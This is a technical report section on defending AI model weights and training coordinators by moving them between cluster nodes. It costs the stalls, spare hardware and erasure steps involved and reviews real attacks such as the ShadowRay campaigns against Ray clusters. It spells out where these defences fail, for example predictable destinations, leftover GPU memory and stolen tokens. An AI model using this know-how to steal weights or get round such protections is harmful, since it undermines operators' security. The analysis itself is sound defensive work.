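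Several approvers can make the choice itself harder to manipulate. Suppose three servers have to choose among nodes numbered 0 to 999:

1. Each server picks a random number in that range and publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it.
2. Once all three commitments are public, the servers reveal their numbers.
3. The servers add the numbers together, and the last three digits of the total identify the new node.

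If at least one server is honest and picks at random, the others can't control the total, because they committed to their numbers before they saw its number. A dishonest server can still refuse to reveal its number if the result doesn't suit the attacker. If the operator then repeats the draw, the chance that the destination is compromised rises from 1% to 2% for an attacker who has compromised ten nodes. With unlimited repeats, the attacker would eventually succeed, so the operator should treat a refusal as a possible attack.

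The servers also have to enforce the result, for example by having nodes accept a move only if two of the three servers sign it. As with three coordinators, an attacker must compromise two servers to order a move but only one to learn where the secret is. If one administrator's account controls all three servers, an attacker who steals it can bypass the approval system.

### Secret elections

Some blockchains choose participants secretly, so that even the other participants don't know who was chosen. Algorand does this with verifiable random functions. Each participant combines a shared public number with a secret key to produce an unpredictable number and a proof that the number is correct. A participant is chosen if its number is below a threshold. Only that participant knows the result until it publishes the proof, which anyone can check with its public key.

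This method can produce no winner or several. If each of 1,000 nodes has a 0.1% chance of winning, there is no winner 37% of the time, one winner 37% of the time and more than one 26% of the time. Algorand has rules for settling cases with no winner or several. Single secret leader election avoids them by choosing exactly one winner. In one version, every participant submits a disguised ticket, and participants take turns shuffling the tickets and changing their disguises. A public random number then selects one ticket, which only the participant that submitted it can recognise.

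A centrally run cluster meets some of the assumptions behind these methods. The operator can easily list the members, give each a key and publish a fresh random number. Making the nodes independent is harder. Algorand assumes that honest users hold more than two-thirds of the currency, and its participants run their own machines. In a cluster, one company manages every node, and the nodes are nearly identical. An attacker who took over the management system could read the nodes' keys and see which node had been chosen.

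A participant chosen to propose a block in Algorand publishes its message together with proof that it was chosen, so attacking it afterwards achieves little. But a training coordinator may stay in place for hours while thousands of workers contact it. A secret election would stop an attacker from preparing an attack on the next coordinator, but it wouldn't hide that coordinator once it started work.

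Relocation also has to deliver a secret to the winner, whereas a blockchain participant already has everything it needs. In principle, each disguised ticket could include a new public key that doesn't identify its node. The old node could encrypt the secret with the winning ticket's key and send it to all 1,000 nodes, and only the winner could decrypt it. Nobody could inspect the winner before the old node sent the secret, so the operator would have to check every node before accepting its ticket. Broadcasting a 32-byte key would take almost no bandwidth, but broadcasting the 3.6-terabyte model would take 3.6 petabytes of traffic per move.

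## Moving model weights to another node: steps and costs

Sending a model to one new node takes far less traffic than broadcasting it to a thousand, but the operator also has to prepare the new node and clean the old one.

### The steps of one move

To move an inference server, an operator would take these steps in order:

| Step | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Reserve the new node and check its hardware and software | Another job may take the memory the model needs, or the weights may go to a node that an intruder controls |
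| Release the decryption key to the new node | The node can't read the encrypted weights; if every node has the key already, an intruder on any of them can decrypt a copy |
| Load the weights and check their digital signature | Damaged or altered weights may go into service |
| Warm up the model with test requests | The first users wait while the software finishes starting, or get errors |
| Redirect new requests and finish or transfer the old ones | Users lose answers in progress |
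| Revoke the old node's credentials | An intruder there can keep requesting keys and files |
| Erase the old node's memory and disks | The old node still has a copy, so the move has created a second target |

Both nodes hold the weights for part of every move, because the new node has to be ready before the old one stops. Moving a weight store takes the same steps, except for the warm-up.

A compromised node can falsely report that it is healthy, so the first check should rely on attestation. Revoking credentials blocks later requests but can't undo an earlier theft.

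### How long the transfer takes

The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example has 2 terabytes of weights, which one fully used link of 400 gigabits per second would carry in 40 seconds. If the model can't answer requests during the move, the share of service it loses is:

lost share = stall time / relocation period

A 40-second stall costs 1.1% of service with hourly moves and 0.05% with daily moves.

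Real links can come close to the ideal speed. *fabric-lib* (2025), which describes software for sending data between GPUs, reports 378 gigabits per second on a 400-gigabit link when data is sent in 32-megabyte pieces. At that speed, 2 terabytes would take 42 seconds. With 64-kilobyte pieces, the speed fell to 44 gigabits per second, so the same transfer would take six minutes.

Using many links at once is much faster. The same software sent the weights of a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds, while existing systems can take tens to hundreds of seconds. The inference servers were already running and only needed updated weights, so the 1.3 seconds doesn't include the rest of the start-up.

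Ordinary loading software is often the bottleneck. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed how long it took to load DeepSeek-V4-Pro onto one node with four GPUs. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up 805 gigabytes on disk.

| Method | Loading time |
|---|---|
| Standard loader, from disk | 117 seconds |
| Faster loader, from disk | 73 seconds |
| Faster loader, from the node's ordinary memory | 46 seconds |
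| FlashBoot, from the node's ordinary memory | 2.1 seconds |
| FlashBoot, directly from GPUs on another node | 0.32 seconds |

The hardware could have moved the data from ordinary memory in about 1.2 seconds. The existing loaders spent most of their time handling tens of thousands of separate pieces, so FlashBoot packs the weights into one continuous block. Its 2.1-second figure excludes about a minute spent beforehand reading from disk.

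The 0.32-second copy works only within one rack, where a special network joins the GPUs. Even there, standard communication software took 10 to 110 seconds to set up its connections, a delay that FlashBoot avoids. Zhu and colleagues haven't yet built a version for the ordinary links between racks. An operator who wants the fastest moves must therefore choose from the few nodes in the same rack, which makes the destination easier to guess.

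Fast copying can also help an attacker steal the weights. In FlashBoot, a node needs only a 64-byte handle to read another node's weights directly, if both run the software as the same user and share a memory channel. An intruder who took over a participating node could probably copy the whole model in less than a second.

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode doesn't support direct network transfers to and from GPU memory (NVIDIA, 2025). An operator using that mode would have to send the weights through each node's main processor and encrypt them on the way.

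### Starting the model

Even after the weights are in place, the software takes time to start. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured total start-up times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for models with about 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion.

*Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the 74-second start-up of a seven-billion-parameter model. Loading the weights took only 6.9 seconds. Compiling the model for the GPU took 24.4 seconds, setting up the serving software 17.2, working out how much memory was free for users' conversations 12.6, and launching the first process 7.5.

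Loading matters more for bigger models and slower loaders. Yuan and colleagues found that, for a 30-billion-parameter model, the stage that builds the model and loads its weights took 58 of the 107 seconds of start-up. They made start-up up to 7.2 times faster by running independent steps in parallel and combining many small disk reads.

Much of the other work gives the same result on every node, so the operator needs to do it only once. In Kim and colleagues' system, the first server to start a model puts the weights, the compiled code and other results in a shared memory pool. Each server also keeps a half-started process ready for whichever model comes next. In a test with two servers and an emulated pool, start-up time fell from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

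The pool creates a security risk because every server can read the weights in it and runs the code stored there. An intruder who altered the compiled code could compromise every node that later started the model, so the operator should check signatures on both the code and the weights.

In production, large models take minutes to restart. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,762 restarts over 18 weeks in an NVIDIA cluster running about 150 copies of various models, with a median restart time of 3.5 minutes. The models restarted on the same machines after failures, so these times don't include checking a new node or erasing an old one.

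The next table applies the formula to these times. It includes the 16-minute relocation period that an operator might need against a fast AI-driven attacker, as calculated earlier.

| Stall per move | Daily moves | Hourly moves | Moves every 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds (ideal transfer) | 0.05% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| 3.5 minutes (median restart) | 0.24% | 5.8% | 22% |
| 5 minutes (over 400 billion parameters) | 0.35% | 8.3% | 31% |

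Moving all 150 copies daily would reduce service only slightly. But it would more than quadruple the NVIDIA cluster's average of 46 restarts a day, and something could go wrong during each extra restart.

### Spare nodes and predictable destinations

An operator can avoid most of the stall by preparing a spare node while the old one keeps working, but this requires extra hardware.

In the earlier example, fifty copies of a model each run on two nodes with eight accelerators per node. Suppose each move ties up an extra pair of nodes for 20 minutes while the operator loads the model, finishes old requests and erases the old pair. One spare pair can handle 72 moves a day, enough to move every copy daily. At $3 per accelerator-hour, that pair costs about $420,000 a year and adds 2% to the hardware. Moving every copy hourly would require 17 spare pairs, at about $7.1 million a year.

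Having only one spare pair is a serious weakness because it makes the next destination predictable. After each move, the only free pair is the one the last copy left, so an intruder with a foothold there can wait for the next copy to arrive. Choosing at random among ten spare pairs would make the destination unpredictable, but even with daily moves it would cost $4.2 million a year, ten times as much as the moving itself.

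Some operators may already have the hardware for relocation. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues say that production services routinely keep spare GPUs to cover failures. Relocation could use these spares, but then fewer would be free when a node failed.

### Copying a running process

An operator could save the running process and resume it elsewhere instead of restarting the software, as Azab and Fortes did with a network controller. This is slower with GPUs because the saved state is large. *CRIUgpu* (2025) tested training jobs that used 54 to 58 gigabytes of memory on a single GPU. Saving a job took 77 to 146 seconds, and restoring it took 39 to 145 seconds. Even the fastest case took almost two minutes to save and restore less than 3% of the data in a trillion-parameter model.

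Models that span several GPUs are harder to save. According to *Foundry* (April 2026), the checkpointing built into NVIDIA's driver couldn't handle memory shared between processes, so operators couldn't use it directly on these models.

By September, NVIDIA's Dynamo, a system for serving models, could restore a whole inference engine from a snapshot taken after the engine had warmed up but before it accepted any requests. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues found that when the original GPU was unusable, recovery from a snapshot was 2.1 to 5.4 times faster than an ordinary restart. This is their test closest to relocation, because Dynamo can restore a snapshot on a different GPU of a compatible type.

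Dynamo's fastest method recovers a model in under seven seconds by keeping a second engine ready on the same GPUs. Both engines share one copy of the weights, so the weights don't move.

A snapshot taken before the engine accepts requests also excludes any later tampering, which a copy of a running process would include. However, the snapshot may contain the weights, and if it does, the operator has to encrypt and protect it like any other copy of them. Dynamo can leave the weights out of the snapshot and attach them separately.

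### Conversations in progress

During a conversation, a model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, called the KV cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess that text for each new word. When a move begins, this cache is in the old node's memory. The operator can let each conversation finish on the old node, copy its cache to the new node, or send only the text and have the new node recompute the cache.

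Waiting for conversations to finish is the simplest choice, but one long conversation can delay the whole move. *Mell* (2025) describes a system that copies the caches of some conversations, which uses network capacity, and recomputes the others, which uses processing power. The old node can't free a conversation's memory until its transfer is complete. *CascadeInfer* (2025) describes a system that allows only three transfers at once to avoid slowing the service. Conversations over that limit keep running on the old node, so that node has to keep the weights longer.

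The caches are much smaller than the weights. In *Working Around the Compute Ceiling* (2026), a 31-billion-parameter model's cache for about 97,000 tokens took up 17 gigabytes. At that rate, the caches for a hundred conversations of 10,000 tokens each would take up about 177 gigabytes, which a 400-gigabit link could carry in under four seconds.

Recomputing the cache can be nearly as fast as loading a saved one. With a 12-billion-parameter model and a prompt of about 5,200 tokens, an H100 GPU took 251 milliseconds to produce the first token when it recomputed the cache and 191 milliseconds when it loaded a saved one. On a slower GPU, the times were 1,139 and 391 milliseconds.

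Users might hardly notice a well-managed handover. *GDNShift* (2026) describes moving conversations between two servers while the model was still generating its answer. With a simple method, the new server produced its first output after one second on average. Other methods took 1.75 seconds but delivered twice as many tokens per second during the move, because the old server kept generating. Both servers already had the weights loaded, so these times cover only the last part of a relocation.

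An operator could also drop the caches and replay the interrupted requests, as Dynamo does after a failure. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues say this typically takes seconds. Dropping the caches also means the operator doesn't have to erase users' conversations from another place later.

Any of these methods can fail halfway. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a system that pauses a model and saves its conversations in the node's ordinary memory. If any step fails, the system accepts no new requests until it has restored or rebuilt the model. A relocation system could use the same rule, so that it never puts a half-moved model into service.

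### Data left on the old node

Each move could leave a copy of the weights on the old node, a risk that a store kept in one place doesn't create. If a weight store moves daily to a random node in a cluster of 1,000, about 300 different nodes will have held the weights after a year. The chance of leaving at least one copy behind during that year is 31% if erasure fails once in 1,000 moves, and 97% if it fails once in 100.

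Researchers have long known that GPUs can leave data behind in memory. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) explains that operating systems guarantee that ordinary memory contains only zeros when a program first uses it, but GPUs did not.

*LeftoverLocals* (2024) found a related flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. A malicious program could repeatedly read the GPU's local memory, a small working area, and recover what another program had left there. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between one program and the next.

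A later flaw affected global memory, the much larger area that holds a model's weights. According to AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, a program could read values that another program had left on the same GPU. AMD fixed the flaw in version 6.10 of the Linux kernel and lists its Instinct data-centre accelerators as unaffected. The danger is real, but these findings don't show that weights currently leak this way on the accelerators most likely to run a large model.

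NVIDIA's confidential mode clears memory more carefully. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) says the driver sends signed commands to a security processor on the GPU, which overwrites freed memory with zeros and reports when each piece is finished. An attacker who controls the host machine can't change the commands without detection, but might be able to tamper with the completion reports, which are unprotected. An operator could get stronger assurance by resetting the GPU after every move. NVIDIA says that this reset scrubs the GPU and that the GPU requires one before starting a new confidential session.

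NVIDIA advises operators to use persistence mode, which keeps the driver running when the GPU is idle. In this mode, stopping the model doesn't trigger that reset, so the operator has to order it separately. Erasure is still necessary in confidential mode. *CloakLM* explains that the hardware restricts who can read the weights in GPU memory but stores them there unencrypted.

Several features speed up restarts by keeping the weights in memory. Dynamo can keep them in a separate service after the inference engine stops, and FlashBoot can keep a copy in the node's ordinary memory. To complete a move, the operator must also shut down these services.

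Memory settings can also weaken the separation between programs. On systems that closely link NVIDIA's CPUs and GPUs, the operating system can treat GPU memory as part of its general memory pool. NVIDIA's *Understanding Memory Management on Hardware-Coherent Platforms* warns that Kubernetes containers can then use memory on GPUs that the operator hasn't assigned to them. A newer mode, in which the driver manages GPU memory, prevents this and is now the default in NVIDIA's Kubernetes software.

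Erasing 200 gigabytes of GPU memory by overwriting it should take a fraction of a second at 8 terabytes a second, the memory speed of a recent GPU. Disks are much slower, and overwriting 2 terabytes takes almost seven minutes at an assumed 5 gigabytes a second. An operator can avoid most of that wait by writing only encrypted weights to disk and then destroying the node's copy of the key, as long as nobody has already stolen the key.

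### ADA and scheduled container replacement

*ADA*, the scheduled-restart system that Sheriff and colleagues published in May 2025, is the closest published design to relocation for AI services. It replaces pods, the containers or small groups of containers that Kubernetes starts and stops together. The operator attaches a policy to a service to limit how long each pod may run. A controller tracks each pod's age and, when a pod reaches the limit, has Kubernetes start a new one from the original image (the stored template for its software) and remove the old one.

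Replacing a pod clears its memory and temporary files, including any malicious programs an intruder left there. It doesn't change stored volumes or configuration files unless the operator adds a rule for them. If a volume holds the weights, the new pod uses the same files, so an intruder's changes to them may still affect the model. Every new pod also uses the original image, including any flaw or malicious code in it.

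Saved conversations can also survive a pod restart, so a new pod doesn't necessarily start empty. In a Kubernetes test in *Working Around the Compute Ceiling*, 64% of lookups found saved data after a pod restarted, though the system was designed to preserve that data.

Sheriff and colleagues say that rotation is meant to make stolen credentials useless. Deleting a pod doesn't cancel a password that an intruder has already copied, so rotation does this only if the credentials expire too. The paper recommends automatically replacing secrets on the same schedule as the pods.

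The paper also warns that attackers could steal weights before the next rotation if access controls are weak. It says rotation may not prevent a fast "smash and grab" and may only clean up afterwards. It lists splitting the model across machines and randomising its layout in memory as defences against model theft, but the rotation process it describes does neither.

Replacing pods often can hide an attack, because it may delete the evidence before anyone sees it. The intruder can then break into the new pod in the same way. Sheriff and colleagues suggest keeping permanent logs outside the pods and adjusting the replacement schedule to the level of threat.

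The paper reports no experiments, and nobody has yet tested its claim to be more robust than existing defenses. It proposes measuring how quickly rotation removes an attacker, how much extra work the attacker has to do, how the service performs during rotation, and what resources the system uses. One of its four authors, Zsolt Nemeth, has a commercial interest in the claim because he works for R6 Security, a company that sells this kind of product.

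ADA also doesn't necessarily move anything to a different machine. If Kubernetes starts the new pod on the same node, an intruder who has broken out of the old container still has access to that node. To make ADA relocate the pod every time, an operator would have to exclude the current node as a destination and erase the old node after the move.

For an inference server, the operator may do better to rebuild the same node from clean software while another copy of the model handles its requests. This temporarily takes the node out of service, but it removes an intruder's foothold from the whole machine as well as the container, provided the intruder hasn't altered the firmware. It also avoids copying the weights to another node.

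## Moving a training coordinator: steps and costs

A training coordinator holds little data, so the main cost of moving it is idle time on the accelerators it directs. Thousands of them may be idle until the new coordinator is ready. The delay depends on which coordinator the operator moves, since a large run usually has several.

### What coordinates a large run

The orchestrator, or job scheduler, starts the training program on each node in the run. These programs, called workers, then find one another through a rendezvous service. In PyTorch, a widely used training framework, the operator launching the run names the node that will host this service. According to PyTorch's launch instructions, any node in the cluster can host it, but one with a fast connection is best.

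Each worker has a number, and number 0 is the lead process. The other workers use its address to set up communication, and PyTorch can also run the shared store for connection details on the lead process's node. The lead process also does its share of the training, so the accelerators on its node hold part of the model in memory.

Some companies use Ray, an open-source framework that spreads programs over many machines. Its head node runs a control service that tracks the other nodes and assigns work across the cluster. Ray's *Node Fault Tolerance* describes the head node as a worker node with extra control processes, so it may also run computing tasks.

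| Coordinator | What an attacker in control of it could do |
|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Start programs on the nodes it manages, including programs that read weights or alter checkpoints; stop the run |
| Rendezvous service | Keep workers out or send them to the wrong machines, which stops the run; possibly admit a machine of the attacker's own |
| Lead process | Read the weights on its node; send false updates to other workers; alter any checkpoint it writes |
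| Ray head node | Run code on every worker, and so read weights, change data or stop the run |

An attacker can use a Ray head node without taking it over. Ray's *Security* warns that anyone who can reach the ports for its dashboard, job submission or client software can run any code on the cluster. Ray is built to run whatever code it receives, and it doesn't isolate one job from another. Moving the head node changes the address for these requests but doesn't restrict who can send them.

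### ShadowRay and other attacks on Ray clusters

From September 2023 to March 2024, attackers exploited Ray servers that accepted jobs without a password, according to MITRE's *ShadowRay*. Their targets included organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals. It was the first known campaign to exploit AI workloads through weaknesses in AI infrastructure. Oligo Security reported its scale in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*. Ray's developers disputed that the lack of a password check was a flaw, because they intended Ray only for closed networks, and they didn't patch it.

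*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which came to light in November 2025 and may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent a harmless test job to Ray servers across the internet and noted which ones ran it. They then submitted malicious jobs, and used Ray's scheduler to list every live node in a cluster and run their software on each. That software downloaded itself again every 15 minutes, so deleting it once wasn't enough.

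The attackers mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency. One cluster they took over had more than a thousand nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. They often used only about 60% of a cluster's processing power to avoid attention. One remote session stayed open for 22 hours. They also stole database passwords, and on one server they had access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the attackers could have stolen models, but don't report any model theft.

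More than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet by then, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The figure includes some decoys and does not measure break-ins. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, but no one disputes that the password check is missing.

Relocation would have done almost nothing here. The attackers sent jobs to a public address. If that address still led to the head node after a move, the next job would have arrived as before. If the address had changed, their automated search could have found the new one. Once they had software on every node, any destination inside the cluster was already compromised. A firewall or a password would have kept them out.

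In August 2026, attackers were exploiting another Ray flaw, which let a malicious web page send commands to Ray on a developer's computer through Firefox or Safari. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that Ray had fixed the flaw in November 2025, so only older versions were vulnerable. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), attackers could also use the flaw against other Ray systems on the same network. Moving the cluster's coordinator wouldn't have closed this route, because the attack started on the developer's computer.

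The version that fixed this flaw also introduced authentication, which requires each request to carry a secret token. A malicious web page can't read the token, so the attack fails even if its requests reach Ray. Saglam, whose employer Anyscale develops Ray, wrote in August 2026 that operators still had to switch authentication on. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.61 turns it on by default for every cluster.

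Authentication helps only while the credentials stay secret. Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that attackers were stealing credentials through MLflow, which teams use to record training experiments. MLflow doesn't coordinate training, but an attacker with a working credential can follow a coordinator when it moves.

### The steps of a move

To relocate a coordinator without leaving the old one in charge, an operator would:

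1. Choose a new node, check it and start it from clean software.
2. Let the workers finish the current training step, and save a checkpoint if they have to restart.
3. Stop the old coordinator and block its connections to the workers.
4. Start the new coordinator and load the old one's state.
5. Issue new credentials and cancel the old ones.
6. Reconnect the workers.
7. Confirm that all workers are at the same training step, then resume.

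The third step has to come before the fourth because two active coordinators could give conflicting orders. Ray's *GCS fault tolerance* tells operators to ensure that only one control service is alive at any time. A secret election can hide the choice of the next coordinator but can't remove the previous one, which might ignore an instruction to stop if it is compromised. The operator therefore has to cut it off at the network.

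By default, Ray's control service keeps its state only in memory, and the whole cluster fails if that state is lost. To move the service, an operator must first store the state in an outside database or on a disk that can be attached to the new node. The database becomes another fixed target. An attacker who altered its contents could pass false state to every later coordinator, however often the operator moved the service.

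Ray's documentation recommends giving workers a domain name for the control service if its network address may change. While workers reconnect, the cluster can't add nodes or start new worker processes, but work already in progress continues. By default, a node shuts down if it can't reconnect within 60 seconds.

*GCS Fault Tolerance*, a discussion on Ray's user forum, describes a small test in which the head ran alone on one node and a worker ran on another. When the testers deleted the head's node, Kubernetes started a new head elsewhere. It was ready in 64 seconds, including the time to download its software, and the worker kept running without a restart. When the testers prevented a replacement head from starting, the worker lasted about ten minutes, because Ray's Kubernetes software extends the time a worker can run without a head to 600 seconds. With the usual limit of 60 seconds, the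 cluster would probably have lost its worker during the 64-second move.

A test with one worker is weak evidence of how thousands would behave. In another discussion, *WorkerPods Unexpectedly Restart When Injecting Failures into Ray HeadPod*, a team using an older version of Ray killed processes on the head 219 times and found that workers sometimes restarted too. An operator would have to repeat the test on a large cluster before relying on frequent moves.

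Replacing credentials is harder than moving the process. Every node in a Ray cluster uses the same token, which never expires, and Ray's instructions for changing it involve stopping the cluster and restarting it with a new one. The quick move in the forum test leaves the old token valid, so an intruder who stole it from any worker could submit jobs to the new head. Replacing the token during the move interrupts all the work. Operators could avoid this choice by putting a separate gateway in front of Ray that gives each user a short-lived credential, provided intruders couldn't bypass it.

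### What each move costs

If a move makes the accelerators wait, the cost is:

lost accelerator-hours = accelerators × stall time in hours

If each move stalls a 16,384-accelerator run for 60 seconds, the run loses 273 accelerator-hours per move, or about $820 at the earlier price of $3 an hour. Hourly moves would waste 1.7% of the cluster's capacity and cost $7.2 million a year. Daily moves would waste 0.07% and cost about $300,000 a year.

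Moving only a light control process can lose far less training time, because the workers keep training. The main risk is that something fails during the move. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training run for Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, took 54 days on up to 16,000 GPUs and failed every 2.7 hours on average, or about 480 times. If the operator had moved a control process every hour and each move had taken 64 seconds, about nine of those failures would have happened during a move. The moves would have delayed the response to each of the nine by 32 seconds on average, or under five minutes in total over the 54 days.

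To get this low cost, an operator has to keep the control process off the nodes that compute. A lead process can't move so easily, because its node holds part of the model and has direct connections to other nodes. In ordinary training software, replacing one node means restarting the whole job. Lao and colleagues give an average of 6.47 minutes for a production job on 8,192 GPUs:

| Stage of the restart | Minutes |
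|---|---|
| Stop the job and clean up | 0.52 |
| Assign nodes again | 1.50 |
| Load the checkpoint | 1.56 |
| Connect the GPUs to one another | 1.09 |
| Warm up the software | 1.80 |

These times vary widely between systems. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which connecting 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds, about 15 times as long as the table lists for four times as many GPUs.

Lao and colleagues built TrainMover to replace nodes without a full restart. While training continues, the new node loads a checkpoint and runs a trial training step, using recorded messages in place of those from other machines. This completes the slow, one-time setup. The system then pauses the job at the end of a step, copies the latest state from the old node to the new one, and switches only the connections that have changed.

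On 1,024 GPUs, a planned replacement with TrainMover paused training for less than 20 seconds. A restart took nearly 300 seconds, not counting the time to clean up and reassign nodes. When the researchers replaced machines every ten minutes, the job kept 97% of its productive time with TrainMover and 42% with restarts. The 97% agrees with the formula, since 20 seconds is 3.3% of ten minutes. This is the closest published test to relocation in a training run, but its purpose was maintenance and load balancing, and it included no attacker.

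Newer systems are designed mainly for unplanned failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a run divided into groups that each train a copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. At about 100,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on productive training from 44% to 80%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that keeping standby machines ready made recovery up to 10.87 times faster on 16,384 GPUs.

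A planned move should take less time than recovery from a failure because no work is lost. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports an 88-second recovery on 64 GPUs with a standby machine already prepared. The cluster spent 53 of those seconds repeating work done since the last checkpoint. An operator who moved a node at the end of a training step could skip that part.

The next table applies the measured stalls to a run with 16,384 accelerators. It assumes each stall would last as long as it did in the original cluster, and it includes the 16-minute relocation period from the earlier examples.

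| Stall per move | Accelerator-hours lost | Daily moves | Hourly moves | Moves every 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (TrainMover, 1,024 GPUs) | 91 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 60 seconds (assumed) | 273 | 0.07% | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 3 minutes (one group restarts, about 100,000 GPUs) | 819 | 0.2% | 5% | 19% |
| 6.47 minutes (full restart, 8,192 GPUs) | 1,767 | 0.4% | 11% | 40% |
| 10 minutes (full recovery, about 100,000 GPUs) | 2,731 | 0.7% | 17% | 63% |

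Daily moves are affordable with any of these systems. Moves every 16 minutes are realistic only with a system like TrainMover, and even then they would cost about $9 million a year in lost accelerator time.

TrainMover would need changes before an operator could use it for security. The new node copies its state from the old one, including any changes an attacker has made. The recorded messages can take up almost 300 gigabytes for a very large model, and the operator would have to protect them because they contain data from the training run. The program that directs the moves stays in place, so it would need the same protection as the orchestrator.

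An unpredictable destination would be easier to find for a training coordinator than for a large inference model. Lao and colleagues say that Alibaba keeps 6% of its GPUs in reserve. For a run on 2,048 nodes of eight accelerators each, that would be about 123 spare nodes. If all were equally suitable, an attacker would have a 0.8% chance of guessing the coordinator's next node.

The operator could also move several nodes at once to hide which one runs the lead process. In smaller tests, TrainMover's pause was at most 6.15 seconds, whether it replaced 4% or 33% of the GPUs. But each extra node needs a spare, so a reserve of 6% would limit how many could move at the same time.

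### Using restarts that failures already cause

A run that fails every 2.7 hours on average restarts about nine times a day, and an operator could move the coordinator during each restart without stalling the run again. The timing of the moves would be hard to predict, but if failures are equally likely at every moment, one gap in 20 between moves would last longer than eight hours.

The operator could limit the gaps between moves by ordering one whenever four hours pass without a failure. At Llama 3's failure rate, this would add about 2.6 moves a day, compared with six if the operator ignored failures and moved every four hours. If each move required a full restart of 6.47 minutes, the extra moves would take 1.2% of the run's time instead of 2.7%.

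Larger runs fail more often. Lao and colleagues cite an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, and Kim and colleagues cite a projection of 0.23 hours for one on 131,072. At that projected rate, failures would stop the larger job about every 14 minutes, slightly more often than the 16-minute schedule would.

However, engineers are trying to eliminate these restarts. *MoFa* (2025) distinguishes failures that require restarting every node in the job from those that require replacing only the faulty part. *PHOENIX* (2026) swaps a spare node into a run without restarting the rest, and Leto recovers on the same hardware whenever it still works. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and in a separate study on 256 GPUs, restarting the processes could fix 73%. An operator with one of these systems would have fewer full restarts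 during which to move the coordinator, and moving it during a short local repair could lengthen the interruption.

Attackers can also cause failures. An intruder on one worker could crash it repeatedly, forcing a move each time, until the coordinator landed on a compromised node. With footholds on ten of 1,000 nodes, as in the earlier example, the chance of this reaches 50% after 69 moves. If the operator moved the coordinator at every failure, ordinary failures alone would cause that many moves in about eight days. Over a 54-day run, the chance would be 99%.

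These moves would therefore help an attacker who needs only a moment on the coordinator to send false instructions. The operator could instead use the same restarts to rebuild the coordinator's node in place, much as Spire does with copies of a grid controller.

### Rotating the aggregator in federated learning

Federated learning also has a coordinator, a server called the aggregator. Participants such as hospitals or phone owners train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to the aggregator, which combines them. A participant can poison the model by sending harmful updates, and whoever controls the aggregator can alter the result directly.

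*Federated and Transfer Learning* (2022), a survey of attacks and defenses, suggests randomly moving the components of such a system so that what an intruder has learned about it becomes useless. The proposal would cover rotating the aggregator among participants, but the survey doesn't test it and gives no figures for accuracy or overhead.

Researchers have studied how to change what the aggregator does more closely than how to move it. In *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (2024), the server keeps several rules for combining updates, each designed to limit the effect of harmful updates. It picks one at random each round so that an attacker can't tailor an update to the rule in use. The paper proves that, with a suitable learning rate, training still settles close to a stable solution on average. The server never moves, so this defense protects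 it from dishonest participants but not from an intruder on its machine.

A successful test of a rotating aggregator would be weak evidence that rotation protects a company's training cluster. Large training runs generally have no aggregator, because the accelerators exchange and combine their updates directly. Rotation in federated learning can also spread power among participants who don't trust one another, but a single company owns every node in its cluster and probably manages them all with the same software. Random rotation would also eventually put a dishonest participant in charge, just as random moves would eventually bring a coordinator to a compromised node.

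## Changing the form or memory layout of weights instead of their location

Relocation leaves the weights unchanged, so a thief can still combine parts copied on different days. An operator could instead leave the model on its node and keep changing the weights' values, so that those parts don't fit together. Other defenses keep the values the same and change where they are stored in a chip's memory or in a file.

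### Transforming the weights at intervals

Brown and colleagues tested an idea they credit to Buck Shlegeris, who described it in 2023 as "model rotation". It works because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs. At intervals, the operator picks one of these sets at random, clears the GPU's memory and loads the new set onto the same server.

In the simplest case, a model contains two numbers, 6 and 2, and uses only their product, 12. The operator can divide the first by 3 and multiply the second by 3, which changes them to 2 and 6 but keeps the product at 12. A thief who took the first number before the change and the second afterward would have 6 and 6, whose product is 36.

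The same trick works on attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each word should draw on the others. Attention uses a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and in its basic form the result depends only on the product W_Qᵀ W_K. The operator picks a random invertible matrix O and makes two replacements:

W_Q′ = (O⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q

W_K′ = O W_K

The product stays the same because O⁻¹ cancels O:

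W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ = W_Qᵀ O⁻¹ O W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

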